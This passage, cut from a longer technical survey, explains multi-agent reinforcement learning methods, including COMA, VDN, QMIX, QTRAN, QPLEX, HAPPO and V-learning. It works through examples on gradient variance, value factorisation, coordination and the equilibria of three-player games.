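If each robot collects half the time and does nothing otherwise, the advantage of collecting is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for the two robots next to the item and 0 for the third. The average being subtracted, called a counterfactual baseline, doesn't depend on the action the agent took, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The accuracy of the advantage depends on the critic, which may have to estimate the value of joint actions the agents have never tried. Foerster and colleagues found that COMA beat other actor-critic methods in StarCraft battles, but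 it performed poorly on harder maps in later tests.

### How the learning signal weakens

Lowe and colleagues use a simple game to argue that policy gradients become less reliable as the number of agents grows. Each of $N$ agents chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and all receive a reward of 1 if they make the same choice. They state that a gradient estimated from one sample points in the right direction with probability proportional to $0.5^N$.

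The proposition is wrong as printed, because at this starting point the true gradient is zero. Let $\theta_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ chooses 1. The expected reward and its slope are

$$J = \prod_j \theta_j + \prod_j (1 - \theta_j), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} \theta_j - \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - \theta_j)$$

When every probability is 0.5, the two products in the slope are equal and cancel. If one agent becomes more likely to choose 1, the chance that all agree on 1 rises by as much as the chance that all agree on 0 falls.

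The proof in the paper's appendix switches to a different game, in which the agents get the reward only if they all choose 1. The argument does work for this game. The slope is now $0.5^{N-1}$, rather than the $0.5^N$ printed in the proof, which loses a factor of two. An agent estimates the slope by multiplying the reward by the derivative of the log-probability of its action. This gives 2 if all the agents chose 1 and 0 otherwise, so a sample contains a signal with probability $0.5^N$:

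| Agents | Chance that a sample contains a signal | True gradient | Variance of the estimate | Gradient divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.063 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0039 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0000019 | 0.0000038 | 0.00098 |

The variance of the gradient estimate falls as agents are added, because almost every estimate is 0, but the gradient falls faster than the standard deviation. To bring the standard deviation of the averaged estimate down to the size of the gradient, the learner has to average $2^N - 1$ samples, which is 3 for two agents and 1,023 for ten.

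Lowe and colleagues suggest that a centralised critic helps by removing uncertainty about the other agents' actions. In this game, however, even a perfect centralised critic returns the reward the agents have just received, so using it in place of the reward changes nothing. COMA's baseline helps a little, because agent $i$ gets a signal whenever all the others choose 1, whatever it chooses itself. With ten agents, this raises its chance of a signal to 1 in 512. The main problem is still that the agents rarely come close to earning the reward.

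### How the variance grows

The signal weakens much more slowly when the agents' contributions add up. Suppose each agent's choice adds $x_i = 1$ or $x_i = -1$ to the shared reward, again with equal probability. Agent $i$'s gradient estimate is then

$$2x_i \sum_j x_j = 2 + 2x_i \sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

The gradient estimate has a mean of 2 for any number of agents $N$, and its variance is $4(N-1)$. With ten agents, 9 samples must be averaged to reduce the standard deviation to the size of the gradient, whereas the previous game needed 1,023. If the critic evaluated only agent $i$'s own action, every estimate would be exactly 2.

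Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a general limit on this extra variance. If the critics are exact, using a joint critic instead of one that values only the agent's own action adds at most

$$(N-1)\,\frac{\epsilon^2 B^2}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most that any one agent's action can change the expected return, relative to the average over that agent's possible actions, and $B$ is the largest possible size of $\nabla \log \pi_i$. In the example, $\epsilon = 1$, $B = 2$ and $\gamma = 0$, so the extra variance of $4(N-1)$ equals the maximum. In other games the extra variance can be smaller, and it can even shrink as agents are added, as in the game where all agents had to choose 1.

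Kuba and colleagues also proved that COMA's baseline removes the factor $N-1$ from this limit. The remaining noise comes from the agent's own exploration, and it can be large if one agent's action can undo everyone else's mistakes. To reduce it, they derived the baseline that minimizes variance, which gives more weight to unlikely actions. In an example where the agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% and values of 2, 1 and 100, this baseline reduces the variance by about a third compared with COMA's.

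In a StarCraft battle with 27 learning agents, the size of the gradient varied about 40% less with the new baseline. On another map, the baseline raised the win rate of multi-agent PPO from zero to 90%. For a fair comparison, Kuba and colleagues ran PPO without its usual way of estimating advantages, so the improvement over a standard version might be smaller.

In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) measured the variance in a one-step game where $N$ agents choose among $N$ resources and share a penalty for congestion. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to 5,700 with 1,500, so 300 times as many agents produced about 640 times the variance, slightly more than linear growth. They argue that the noise keeps growing with $N$ even in credit-assignment methods such as COMA. The result about COMA's baseline, which seems to contradict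 this, assumes an exact critic. A critic learned from shared returns makes errors, and these could grow with the number of agents.

Yang and Liu also compared MAPPO and IPPO, the centralised and independent versions of PPO, with a new method on a task where agents assign computing jobs to servers. The new method uses an engineering model to calculate efficient server loads, then tells each agent during training whether its action moved the system towards them. The variance of this extra signal levelled off at about 2 in the congestion game. The table shows the rewards in the job-assignment task, where higher is better:

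| Agents | New method | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −11.0 | −21.6 | −23.0 |
| 10 | −9.7 | −29.4 | −28.7 |

With two agents, all three methods performed about equally well. The gap widened as agents were added, as one would expect if noise from other agents were limiting PPO's performance. But the new method also has knowledge about good server loads that the other two lack, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of lower noise.

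## Methods that avoid enumerating joint actions

Ten agents with ten actions each have 10 billion joint actions but only 100 individual ones. Several families of methods keep the number of calculations close to the number of individual actions. To do this, most either assume something about how the agents' actions combine or accept an outcome that no agent can improve alone.

### Adding up individual values

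Value factorisation builds the value of a joint action from one smaller value function per agent. The simplest version is value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) for agents that share one reward. VDN adds the individual values up:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

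Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far. Only one term depends on each agent's action, so the largest sum consists of the largest individual terms. The Q-learning target is then

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{a_i'} Q_i(h_i', a_i')$$

When ten agents each choose the best of their own ten actions separately, the maximisation takes 100 values instead of 10 billion. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) attributes VDN's scalability to this separate maximisation. The learner trains the agents' networks together so that the sum of their values matches the target. After training, each agent uses its own network to pick the action with the highest value, without needing to know what the others see.

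The sum also assigns credit. In the earlier example, two robots are next to an item and a third is elsewhere. If each robot tries to collect half the time, then in the best-fitting sum, collecting is worth 0.5 more than doing nothing for each of the first two robots, and no more than doing nothing for the third.

In a one-step game where the agents choose independently, these differences equal those an independent learner would get by averaging its rewards, but VDN estimates them with less noise. If each of ten agents adds 1 or −1 to the reward at random, the other nine agents give an independent learner's rewards a variance of 9. VDN can fit every reward exactly, because its other nine terms account for those agents. But if an independent learner's averages rank the wrong action highest, VDN's values will too.

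### Mixing individual values

A sum is a stricter requirement than decentralised agents need. They only need their individual best actions to form the best joint action:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \left( \arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_N} Q_N(h_N, a_N) \right)$$

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this condition individual-global-max, or IGM. A year earlier, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, had proposed a way to meet it with something more flexible than a sum. They require only that

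$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

If raising an individual value can never lower the total, the agents maximise the total by each maximising their own value.

QMIX combines the individual values in a mixing network with nonnegative weights, so the total can't fall when an individual value rises. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, take the true state as input and produce those weights, using an absolute value to keep them nonnegative. Feeding the state directly into the mixing network would also prevent the total from falling when any state variable rises, which makes no sense for a variable like an enemy's health. The agents need the mixing network and the true state only during training.

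Rashid and colleagues show how QMIX differs from VDN with a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses between two payoff tables. In the first, every joint action gives a reward of 7. In the second, the reward is 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best additive fit to the second table gives 6.5 for both choosing B, and VDN learned 6.51, so agent 1 chose the first table and the agents received 7. QMIX learned the correct value, and its agents received 8.

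On six StarCraft II combat maps, QMIX performed best or about as well as VDN. Its lead was largest where the army mixed unit types. On two of those maps, VDN did worse than a fixed rule of attacking the nearest enemy. Part of QMIX's gain came from using the true state during training. On two maps with mixed units, a version trained without the state did about as well as VDN or slightly better.

QMIX can't exactly represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same step. Partial observability can also prevent exact representation, because an agent that can't tell two states apart has to rank its actions the same way in both.

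### When the best joint action looks worst

Son and colleagues tested both methods on a game with three actions per agent:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If both agents try all actions equally often, the average reward is −5.33 for A and −4 for B and C. An additive fit therefore ranks A lowest for both agents, and they miss the reward of 8. In the experiment, which used only random actions for 20,000 steps, VDN's and QMIX's agents ended up preferring joint actions with a reward of 0.

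Son and colleagues blame QMIX's failure on the monotonicity constraint. The constraint does rule out an exact fit, but it doesn't rule out the right choice:

| Fit to uniformly sampled data | Both A | Only one A | Neither A | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 8 | −12 | 0 | |
| Best additive fit | −6.22 | −4.89 | −3.56 | 455 |
| Monotonic fit with A ranked lowest | −8 | −8 | 0 | 320 |
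| Monotonic fit with A ranked highest | 8 | −6 | −6 | 288 |

QMIX learned values very close to the third row, although the fourth row has a smaller error and leads to the reward of 8. QMIX probably ranked A lowest early in training because A had the lowest average reward, and gradient descent then couldn't move it to the fourth row's ranking.

The better fit is also fragile, because ranking A highest gives the smaller error only if each agent plays A more than about 32% of the time. Uniform exploration, at 33%, barely meets this condition. Once the agents start to prefer B or C, the wrong ranking fits their data better, which strengthens that preference. VDN's threshold is 37.5%, the same frequency at which A becomes an independent learner's best action.

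### Less restrictive factorisations

QTRAN, which Son and colleagues proposed as a remedy, separates learning the values from choosing the actions. One network learns the joint value $Q(\mathbf{a})$ without any constraint on its shape. The individual networks then have to satisfy two conditions, written here for agents that see the full state:

$$\sum_i Q_i(\bar a_i) = Q(\bar{\mathbf{a}}), \qquad \sum_i Q_i(a_i) \ge Q(\mathbf{a}) \;\text{ for every other } \mathbf{a}$$

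Each $\bar a_i$ is the action with the highest individual value for agent $i$. No other joint action can be better than $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, because its value is at most the sum of its individual values, which is at most the sum for $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, and that sum equals the value of $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$. The second condition allows the sum to be too high for other joint actions. In the game above, QTRAN learned values of 3.84 and 4.16 for A, which add up to the correct 8, but when agent 1 chose A and agent 2 chose B, the sum was 6.13 instead of −12. With partial observability, a third network adds a correction that depends on what the agents have observed but not on their actions.

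Son and colleagues also tested predators that earned 1 for catching prey together and lost between 0.5 and 1.5 when one caught it alone. With four predators and the two larger penalties, VDN and QMIX learned to keep away from the prey. QTRAN's basic version also failed to earn a positive reward at the largest penalty, but a variant with a stricter second condition kept improving. QTRAN enforces both conditions only approximately, by penalising violations in sampled data, so the argument that the agents' favourite actions are optimal may not hold for the trained networks.

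QPLEX, published by Wang and colleagues in 2021, builds the IGM condition into the network instead:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = V(s) + \sum_i \lambda_i(s, \mathbf{a})\, A_i(s, a_i), \qquad A_i \le 0, \quad \lambda_i > 0$$

Each agent's highest-valued action has $A_i = 0$, and the weights $\lambda_i$ may depend on the whole joint action. This form can represent the game above exactly. Let $V = 8$, and let $A_i$ be 0 for action A and −1 for actions B and C. If only one agent deviates from A, a weight of 20 on its term gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both deviate, weights of 4 each give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0.

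A network that can represent the right values may still fail to learn them. Suppose QPLEX's agents currently prefer B. Then $V$ is the value of both choosing B, and QPLEX can't give any other joint action a higher value. The network can still fit the −12s, but its value for both choosing A can't exceed $V$, so the agents have no reason to switch.

In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tao, Wang and colleagues call a joint action a stable point if agents that start out preferring it still prefer it after training. Earlier proofs covered only agents that already preferred the best joint action. Tao and colleagues show that QPLEX can have several stable points that aren't optimal. They find a different fault in the method from *Weighted QMIX* (2020), which gives less weight to errors on joint actions that look worse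 than the one agents currently prefer. In some games, the best joint action isn't a stable point of that method, so agents that find it move away again.

The paper's own method, multi-round value factorisation, repeats the search and removes each answer it has already found. In the paper's example game, the reward is 8 if both agents choose A, 3 if both choose B and 5 if both choose C. It is −12 if only one agent chooses A, and 0 if one chooses B and the other chooses C.

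1. In the first round, a monotonic factorisation settles on C and C, for 5.
2. The learner subtracts 5 from every joint value and replaces negative results with zero. Only both choosing A still has a positive value, 3, so the second round finds it.
3. Subtracting 8 leaves nothing above zero. The third round can't improve on the second, and the agents play A.

The −12s no longer matter in the second round because they have become zeros, like everything else. If the values are accurate, the monotonic network is ideal and exploration is suitable, each round strictly improves the choice until it reaches the best joint action.

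In random games with three agents and five actions, the method always found the best outcome, while QTRAN and Weighted QMIX reached only moderate ones. With five agents and eight actions, it did better than the others but often missed the good outcomes because they were so rare. In a predator-prey task with eight agents, the older methods mostly stopped trying to catch prey when the penalty for a solo capture was 5, but the new method didn't. But each agent's network takes the whole team's choice from the previous round as input, and a joint value network determines when to stop. The agents therefore have to share information before every step, which VDN and QMIX don't require.

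### Coordination graphs

Another way to handle interactions between actions is to model only the ones that matter. In a coordination graph, which Guestrin and colleagues used in 2002, agents are points and lines join those whose actions interact. With pairwise interactions, the joint value is

$$Q(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{(i,j) \in E} q_{ij}(s, a_i, a_j)$$

where $E$ is the set of lines. Rashid and colleagues describe VDN as the extreme case with no lines at all, where each agent has only a term of its own.

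Suppose ten agents with ten actions each stand in a row, and each interacts only with its neighbours. Nine tables of 100 entries then describe the joint value. To find the best joint action, agent 1 first finds its best reply to each of agent 2's ten actions. These ten values depend only on agent 2's action, so agent 2 can add them to its table with agent 3 and do the same. After about 900 comparisons, agent 10 knows its best action, and the others look up their replies in reverse order, which gives the exact best joint action. In the game with the 8 and the −12s, a single pairwise table holds every payoff, so the two agents find the joint action with payoff 8.

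The amount of computation depends on the graph. Removing an agent with five neighbours can create a table of their joint actions, which has 100,000 entries if each neighbour has ten actions. If every agent interacts with every other, the search becomes exponential again. The agents also have to pass messages while acting. Rashid and colleagues object that the classical methods need someone to supply the graph in advance.

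### One agent at a time

COMA, the actor-critic method with a counterfactual baseline, changes one agent's action at a time, so it can't find an improvement that requires two agents to change their actions together. If both agents in the game above play B, the baseline is 0 and action A has an advantage of −12 for either agent, so COMA learns to avoid A.

Agents can also decide in sequence, with each taking account of those before it. To see how this divides up the joint problem, let $Q^{1:m}(s, a_1, \dots, a_m)$ be the expected return once the first $m$ agents have chosen, averaged over what the rest might do. With no choices made, it is just $V(s)$. Agent $m$'s advantage is the change its own choice makes:

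$$A^m(s, a_1, \dots, a_m) = Q^{1:m}(s, a_1, \dots, a_m) - Q^{1:m-1}(s, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1})$$

The advantage decomposition lemma states that these changes add up to the advantage of the whole joint action:

$$A(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{m=1}^{N} A^m(s, a_1, \dots, a_m)$$

Every intermediate term appears in the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves $Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - V(s)$. The lemma holds for any order of the agents and, unlike VDN's sum, assumes nothing about the rewards. If each agent in turn finds an action with a positive advantage, the joint action is better than average. Ten agents with ten actions each compare only 100 options this way.

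Better than average may still be far from best. If both agents in the game above choose at random, their average reward is −4.44:

| Choices | Agent 1's advantage | Agent 2's advantage | Joint advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | −0.89 | 13.33 | 12.44 |
| B, then B | 0.44 | 4.00 | 4.44 |

Agent 1 goes first and sees only that A is worse than average, because agent 2 isn't yet likely to match it.

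Heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation (HAPPO), which Kuba and colleagues also developed, applies the lemma to learning updates. The agents collect a batch of data with their current policies and then update one after another in random order. Write $\rho_j$ for the ratio of agent $j$'s new to its old probability of the recorded action. Agent $m$ then maximises the usual PPO objective, with the joint advantage estimate $\hat A$ replaced by

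$$M_m = \left( \prod_{j \text{ before } m} \rho_j \right) \hat A$$

The product reweights the data to show what would happen now that the earlier agents have changed.

Suppose two robots share a narrow door. They earn 1 if exactly one goes through, lose 5 if both try, and get 0 if both wait. When each goes 10% of the time, going is worth $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ to either robot and waiting is worth 0.1. If both respond by going 50% of the time, their average reward falls from 0.13 to −0.75. Under HAPPO, robot 1 updates to 50% first. Robot 2 then weights data in which robot 1 went by 5 and data in which it waited by 0.56, and finds that going is worth −2 and waiting 0.5. Real updates are smaller, but the same conflict arises.

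When agents update their policies one at a time, with exact calculations and a penalty on how far each policy moves, no round of updates can lower the team's return, because an agent can always leave its policy unchanged. The policies approach a Nash equilibrium, but it may not be the best outcome for the team, since both agents playing B in the game above is also a Nash equilibrium.

Like the weights for old replay data, the product of ratios becomes noisy in large teams. In *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, Le and Ta (2026) trained HAPPO on a simulated humanoid whose 17 joints were separate agents, and the variance of the weighted advantages reached a million. They propose capping the product at 1, which biases the estimates but stops the variance from growing with team size. The capped version remained stable in a StarCraft battle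 with 27 agents where HAPPO became unstable. MAPPO, which ignores the effects of other agents' updates, did slightly better than the capped version there.

The Multi-Agent Transformer, published in 2022, decides in sequence while acting as well. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, produces the actions one by one, and each depends on those before it:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}) = \prod_{m=1}^{N} \pi(a_m \mid \mathbf{o}, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1})$$

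Choosing actions in sequence can solve the game that independent agents fail to solve. As long as agent 1 sometimes tries A, agent 2 can learn to answer A with A and B with B. From then on, A is worth 8 to agent 1 and B is worth 0, so agent 1 learns to choose A. Because later agents see the earlier actions, the method also doesn't need HAPPO's product of ratios. However, as Le and Ta note, the agents can't act separately, because each must know the actions of those before it.

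### Learning without action values

All these methods are for agents that share a reward. V-learning, by Jin and colleagues, also works when rewards differ, and it comes with a limit on how much data it needs. It stores the value of each state at each time step but no action values. Each agent also runs a separate bandit algorithm for every state and step, which is a no-regret learner that sees only the result of the action it took. In an episode of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that reaches state $s$ at step $h$ does the following:

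1. It draws an action from that bandit's current policy, then observes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It updates the state's value, where $t$ is the number of visits so far and $\beta_t$ is a bonus that encourages exploration: $V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t) V_h(s) + \alpha_t \left( r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t \right)$, with $\alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}$. It also caps the value at the most the agent could still earn.
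3. It reports a loss of $\left( H - r - V_{h+1}(s') \right)/H$ to the bandit, which adjusts its policy.

Agents that each run a no-regret bandit algorithm don't need to see one another's actions. Ordinary Q-learning can fail to converge when the other agents' policies keep changing, but a no-regret algorithm's guarantee holds however the losses change. When every agent has low average regret, the distribution of their joint actions over time is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

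Let $S$ be the number of states and $A$ the largest number of actions any one agent has. Ignoring logarithmic factors, V-learning needs on the order of $H^5 S A / \varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a CCE from which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. The best earlier method, a centralised one by Liu and colleagues, needed $H^4 S^2 \prod_i A_i / \varepsilon^2$. V-learning's bound has an extra factor of $H$ and one fewer factor of $S$, but the biggest difference is that it replaces the product of all agents' action counts with the largest single agent's action count.

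V-learning needs a finite number of states, few enough to visit each one repeatedly, and every agent has to see the full state. It guarantees a Nash equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. To reproduce the correlation between their actions, the agents must start each episode with a shared random seed that determines which of their past policies they replay. They also have to store those policies, so memory grows with the number of training episodes.

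The replayed policies depend on the history of states. Daskalakis and colleagues' algorithm produces policies that depend only on the current state and time step, but its sample bound is much higher. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) later lowered that bound. The table compares the bounds for 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions per agent and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It omits constants and logarithms, so only large differences are meaningful.

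| Method for finding a CCE | Order of episodes | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised (Liu and colleagues) | $H^4 S^2 \prod_i A_i / \varepsilon^2$ | 10²⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| V-learning | $H^5 S A / \varepsilon^2$ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| State and time step only (Daskalakis and colleagues) | $H^{11} S^3 A / \varepsilon^3$ | 10²¹ | 10²¹ |
| State and time step only (Cui and colleagues) | $H^6 S^2 A / \varepsilon^2$ | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |

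Even 10¹⁰ episodes is far more than anyone would run for such a small game. These are worst-case guarantees, useful mainly for showing that the exponential growth isn't inevitable.

Cui and colleagues also extended the approach to state spaces too large for a table. They assume that each agent's value for its own actions, averaged over what the others do, is a linear function of $d$ known features. Their algorithm stores past policies rather than past experience and uses them to collect fresh data, so the data stay current as the other agents change. It needs on the order of $m^4 H^{10} d^4 / \varepsilon^4$ episodes for $m$ agents, so halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) reduces this factor to four, with only a logarithmic dependence on the number of actions. Neither result covers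 neural networks. Cui and colleagues were partly trying to explain why independent PPO works so well in practice, and their model, like independent PPO, gives each agent a separate value function.

### How the methods do as teams grow

A search over joint actions that takes little compute doesn't ensure good results in large teams. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared 11 methods on cooperative tasks. They ran each method with five random seeds and gave every method the same number of training steps on a given task. The table compares QMIX and QPLEX with two actor-critic methods that have centralised critics, MAPPO and the simpler MAA2C. Higher scores are better.

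| Task | Agents | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 12 by 12 grid | 2 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Foraging, 8 by 8 grid | 3 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Foraging, 20 by 20 grid | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Foraging, 30 by 30 grid | 7 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Foraging, 25 by 25 grid | 8 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Spread | 4 | −1,278 | −767 | −1,190 | −971 |
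| Spread | 5 | −2,531 | −1,801 | −2,313 | −1,910 |
| Spread | 8 | −6,414 | −13,260 | −5,962 | −5,926 |
| Pressure Plate | 4 | −211 | −652 | −282 | −136 |
| Pressure Plate | 6 | −3,462 | −5,184 | −547 | −494 |

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that value factorisation tends to converge to worse policies as the number of agents increases. QMIX and QPLEX were competitive with small teams but fell behind with larger ones in three tasks: foraging, where agents must find food and collect it together; Spread, where they must cover landmarks without colliding; and Pressure Plate, where they stand on plates to open doors for one another.

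The comparison doesn't show why. The larger foraging teams also had larger grids, which made food harder to find. Spread is a cleaner test. QPLEX had the best score in the table with four agents and by far the worst with eight, though its results with eight varied enormously between runs. QMIX trailed MAPPO by only about 8% in that task. Factorisation also isn't the only difference between the methods, since QMIX and QPLEX learn from a replay buffer while the actor-critic methods learn from fresh data. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used default or published settings and didn't tune them for each task.

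Value-decomposition methods did better on some tasks, however. In Cooperative Pong, where two agents keep a ball in play and see only images, QMIX scored 199.6 and MAPPO 13.2. CDS, which builds on QPLEX and encourages agents to behave differently from one another, had the best score in five-agent Spread, −1,642. Some actor-critic methods also did poorly. COMA scored −12,360 in six-agent Pressure Plate, and HAPPO scored 0.00 in the three largest foraging tasks, though it was among the best methods in a simulated warehouse.

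In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had algorithms fight one another while both sides kept learning, with 3 to 25 units per team. QMIX roughly matched the best policy-based method, DOP, in the easier battles, but DOP won clearly in some of the harder ones, including the one with 25 units per side. Li and colleagues take this as evidence for policy-based methods in complex scenarios. But DOP's critic also uses value factorisation, so its success supports combining the two approaches more than it supports giving up factorisation.

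## Why three or more players are harder than two

The number of joint actions grows with every added player. Other problems appear as soon as there is a third player, because several useful guarantees hold only in two-player zero-sum games.

### What two players can rely on

Let $A$ be the table of player 1's rewards in a two-player zero-sum matrix game, and let $x$ and $y$ be the players' policies. Player 1 then earns $x^\top A y$ on average, and player 2 loses the same amount. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that

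$$\max_x \min_y x^\top A y = \min_y \max_x x^\top A y = V$$

On the left, player 1 commits to a policy first, and player 2 replies with the policy that is worst for player 1. On the right, player 2 commits first. Both orders give the same result, $V$, called the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, the value is 0. In matching pennies with a reward of 3 instead of 1 when both choose heads, it is 1/3. Player 1 earns this on average by choosing heads a third of the time, whatever player 2 does.

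All equilibria therefore have the same value. In an equilibrium $(x, y)$, player 2's policy is a best response to $x$, so player 1 earns the least that $x$ can earn, which is at most $V$. Player 1's policy is also a best response to $y$, so player 1 earns the most that any policy can earn against $y$, which is at least $V$. So player 1 earns exactly $V$, and $x$ earns at least $V$ against every opponent. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2011) gives the corresponding result for stochastic games, where an equilibrium between two opponents is a pair of optimal strategies.

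Equilibria are also interchangeable. If player 1 takes $x$ from one equilibrium and player 2 takes $y'$ from another, $x$ earns at least $V$ and $y'$ concedes at most $V$, so $(x, y')$ is an equilibrium too. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth action, "stone", that worked exactly like rock. If one player learned to use rock and the other learned to use stone, their policies would still be in equilibrium.

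These properties justify self-play. An agent can train against copies of itself until it finds an equilibrium, then use its half of that equilibrium against a stranger. It doesn't need to know which equilibrium, if any, the stranger has learned. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes such a policy as unbeatable on average, provided that neither role has an advantage or the players alternate roles. The policy may win less than one that targets the opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. In complicated games, though, opponents make mistakes that reduce their reward even against a policy that isn't designed to exploit them.

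### Adding a player who does nothing

Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who has no choices and absorbs the balance, with a reward of $R_3 = -R_1 - R_2$. Here is Chicken, in which two agents drive towards each other, with such a dummy player:

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay on course | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 stays | 7 | 2 | −9 |
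| Only agent 2 stays | 2 | 7 | −9 |
| Both leave the road | 6 | 6 | −12 |

The dummy can't affect anything, so Chicken keeps its three equilibria, and all the properties from the last section fail. The equilibria still give agent 1 different payoffs, and the two agents still crash if each follows the equilibrium with its own highest payoff. Staying is an equilibrium policy, but it doesn't guarantee agent 1 a payoff of 7, or even the 2 it could secure by leaving.

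Brown and Sandholm use the same construction to show that finding a Nash equilibrium in a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as in a two-player general-sum game, which is PPAD-hard. With three players, the zero-sum condition fixes only the sum of the payoffs. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* that no change of outcome in a zero-sum game can benefit everyone, but it can benefit a subset of the players. When both agents leave instead of staying, each gains 6 and the dummy loses 12.

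### The odd one out

The guarantees also fail when all three players have real choices. Suppose each picks 0 or 1. If one player picks differently from the other two, that player gets −2 and the others get 1 each. If all three match, they all get 0. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies this game with payoffs half as large.

If the other two players choose at random and independently, player 1 is the odd one out a quarter of the time and in a majority of two half the time. Its average reward is $-2 \times \frac14 + 1 \times \frac12 = 0$, whichever number it picks. Independent random play is therefore an equilibrium in which each player's average reward is 0.

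If the other two always pick 0 and player 1 still randomises, player 1 picks 1 half the time and loses 2 when it does, so it loses 1 a round on average. It could avoid this loss by noticing the pattern and switching to 0. It can't avoid the loss if the other two share a coin flip that player 1 can't see, both picking 0 on heads and 1 on tails. Whatever player 1 does, it is then the odd one out half the time and loses 1 a round on average, while the others gain 0.5 each.

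The minimax theorem fails here because the other two may or may not be able to coordinate. Let $b$ and $c$ be their probabilities of picking 0 when they choose independently. Player 1's average reward is then

$$3(b+c) - 4bc - 2 \;\text{ for picking 0}, \qquad b + c - 4bc \;\text{ for picking 1}$$

Picking 0 is better whenever $b + c > 1$. Since $4bc \le (b+c)^2$, it then earns at least $(b+c-1)(2-b-c)$, which is never negative. By symmetry, picking 1 never loses on average when $b + c < 1$. Player 1 can therefore avoid losing if it knows the others' independent policies. The table shows what it earns when everyone plays as well as possible for their side:

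| Order of commitment | Player 1's average reward |
|---|---|
| Player 1 commits, then the other two reply | −1 |
| The other two commit to independent policies, then player 1 replies | 0 |
| The other two commit to a shared hidden coin, then player 1 replies | −1 |

In the first and third rows, players 2 and 3 effectively act as one player with four joint actions, so the theorem holds and the value is −1. The second row differs because independent policies can't produce "both 0 or both 1, with equal probability". Players 2 and 3 then lose the whole advantage of being a team against an opponent that learns their policies. The same gap matters to any team trained together but deployed without a shared source of randomness.

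In a three-player game, a player never gets less in an equilibrium than it could guarantee on its own. It can get more, as in the random equilibrium here, and how much more depends on what the other players do.

A coin isn't always necessary. Ge and colleagues also analyse the reverse game, in which the odd one out wins 2 and the others lose 1 each, on the same scale. If player 2 always picks 0 and player 3 always picks 1, player 1 always matches one of them and loses 1 every round. Players 2 and 3 never have to adapt, and this works even if player 1 knows exactly what they will do.

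### Policies from different equilibria

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the loss of interchangeability with the Lemonade Stand game. Three players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. If nobody randomises, the players are in equilibrium when evenly spaced. There are infinitely many such equilibria, since rotating all three players by the same amount gives another.

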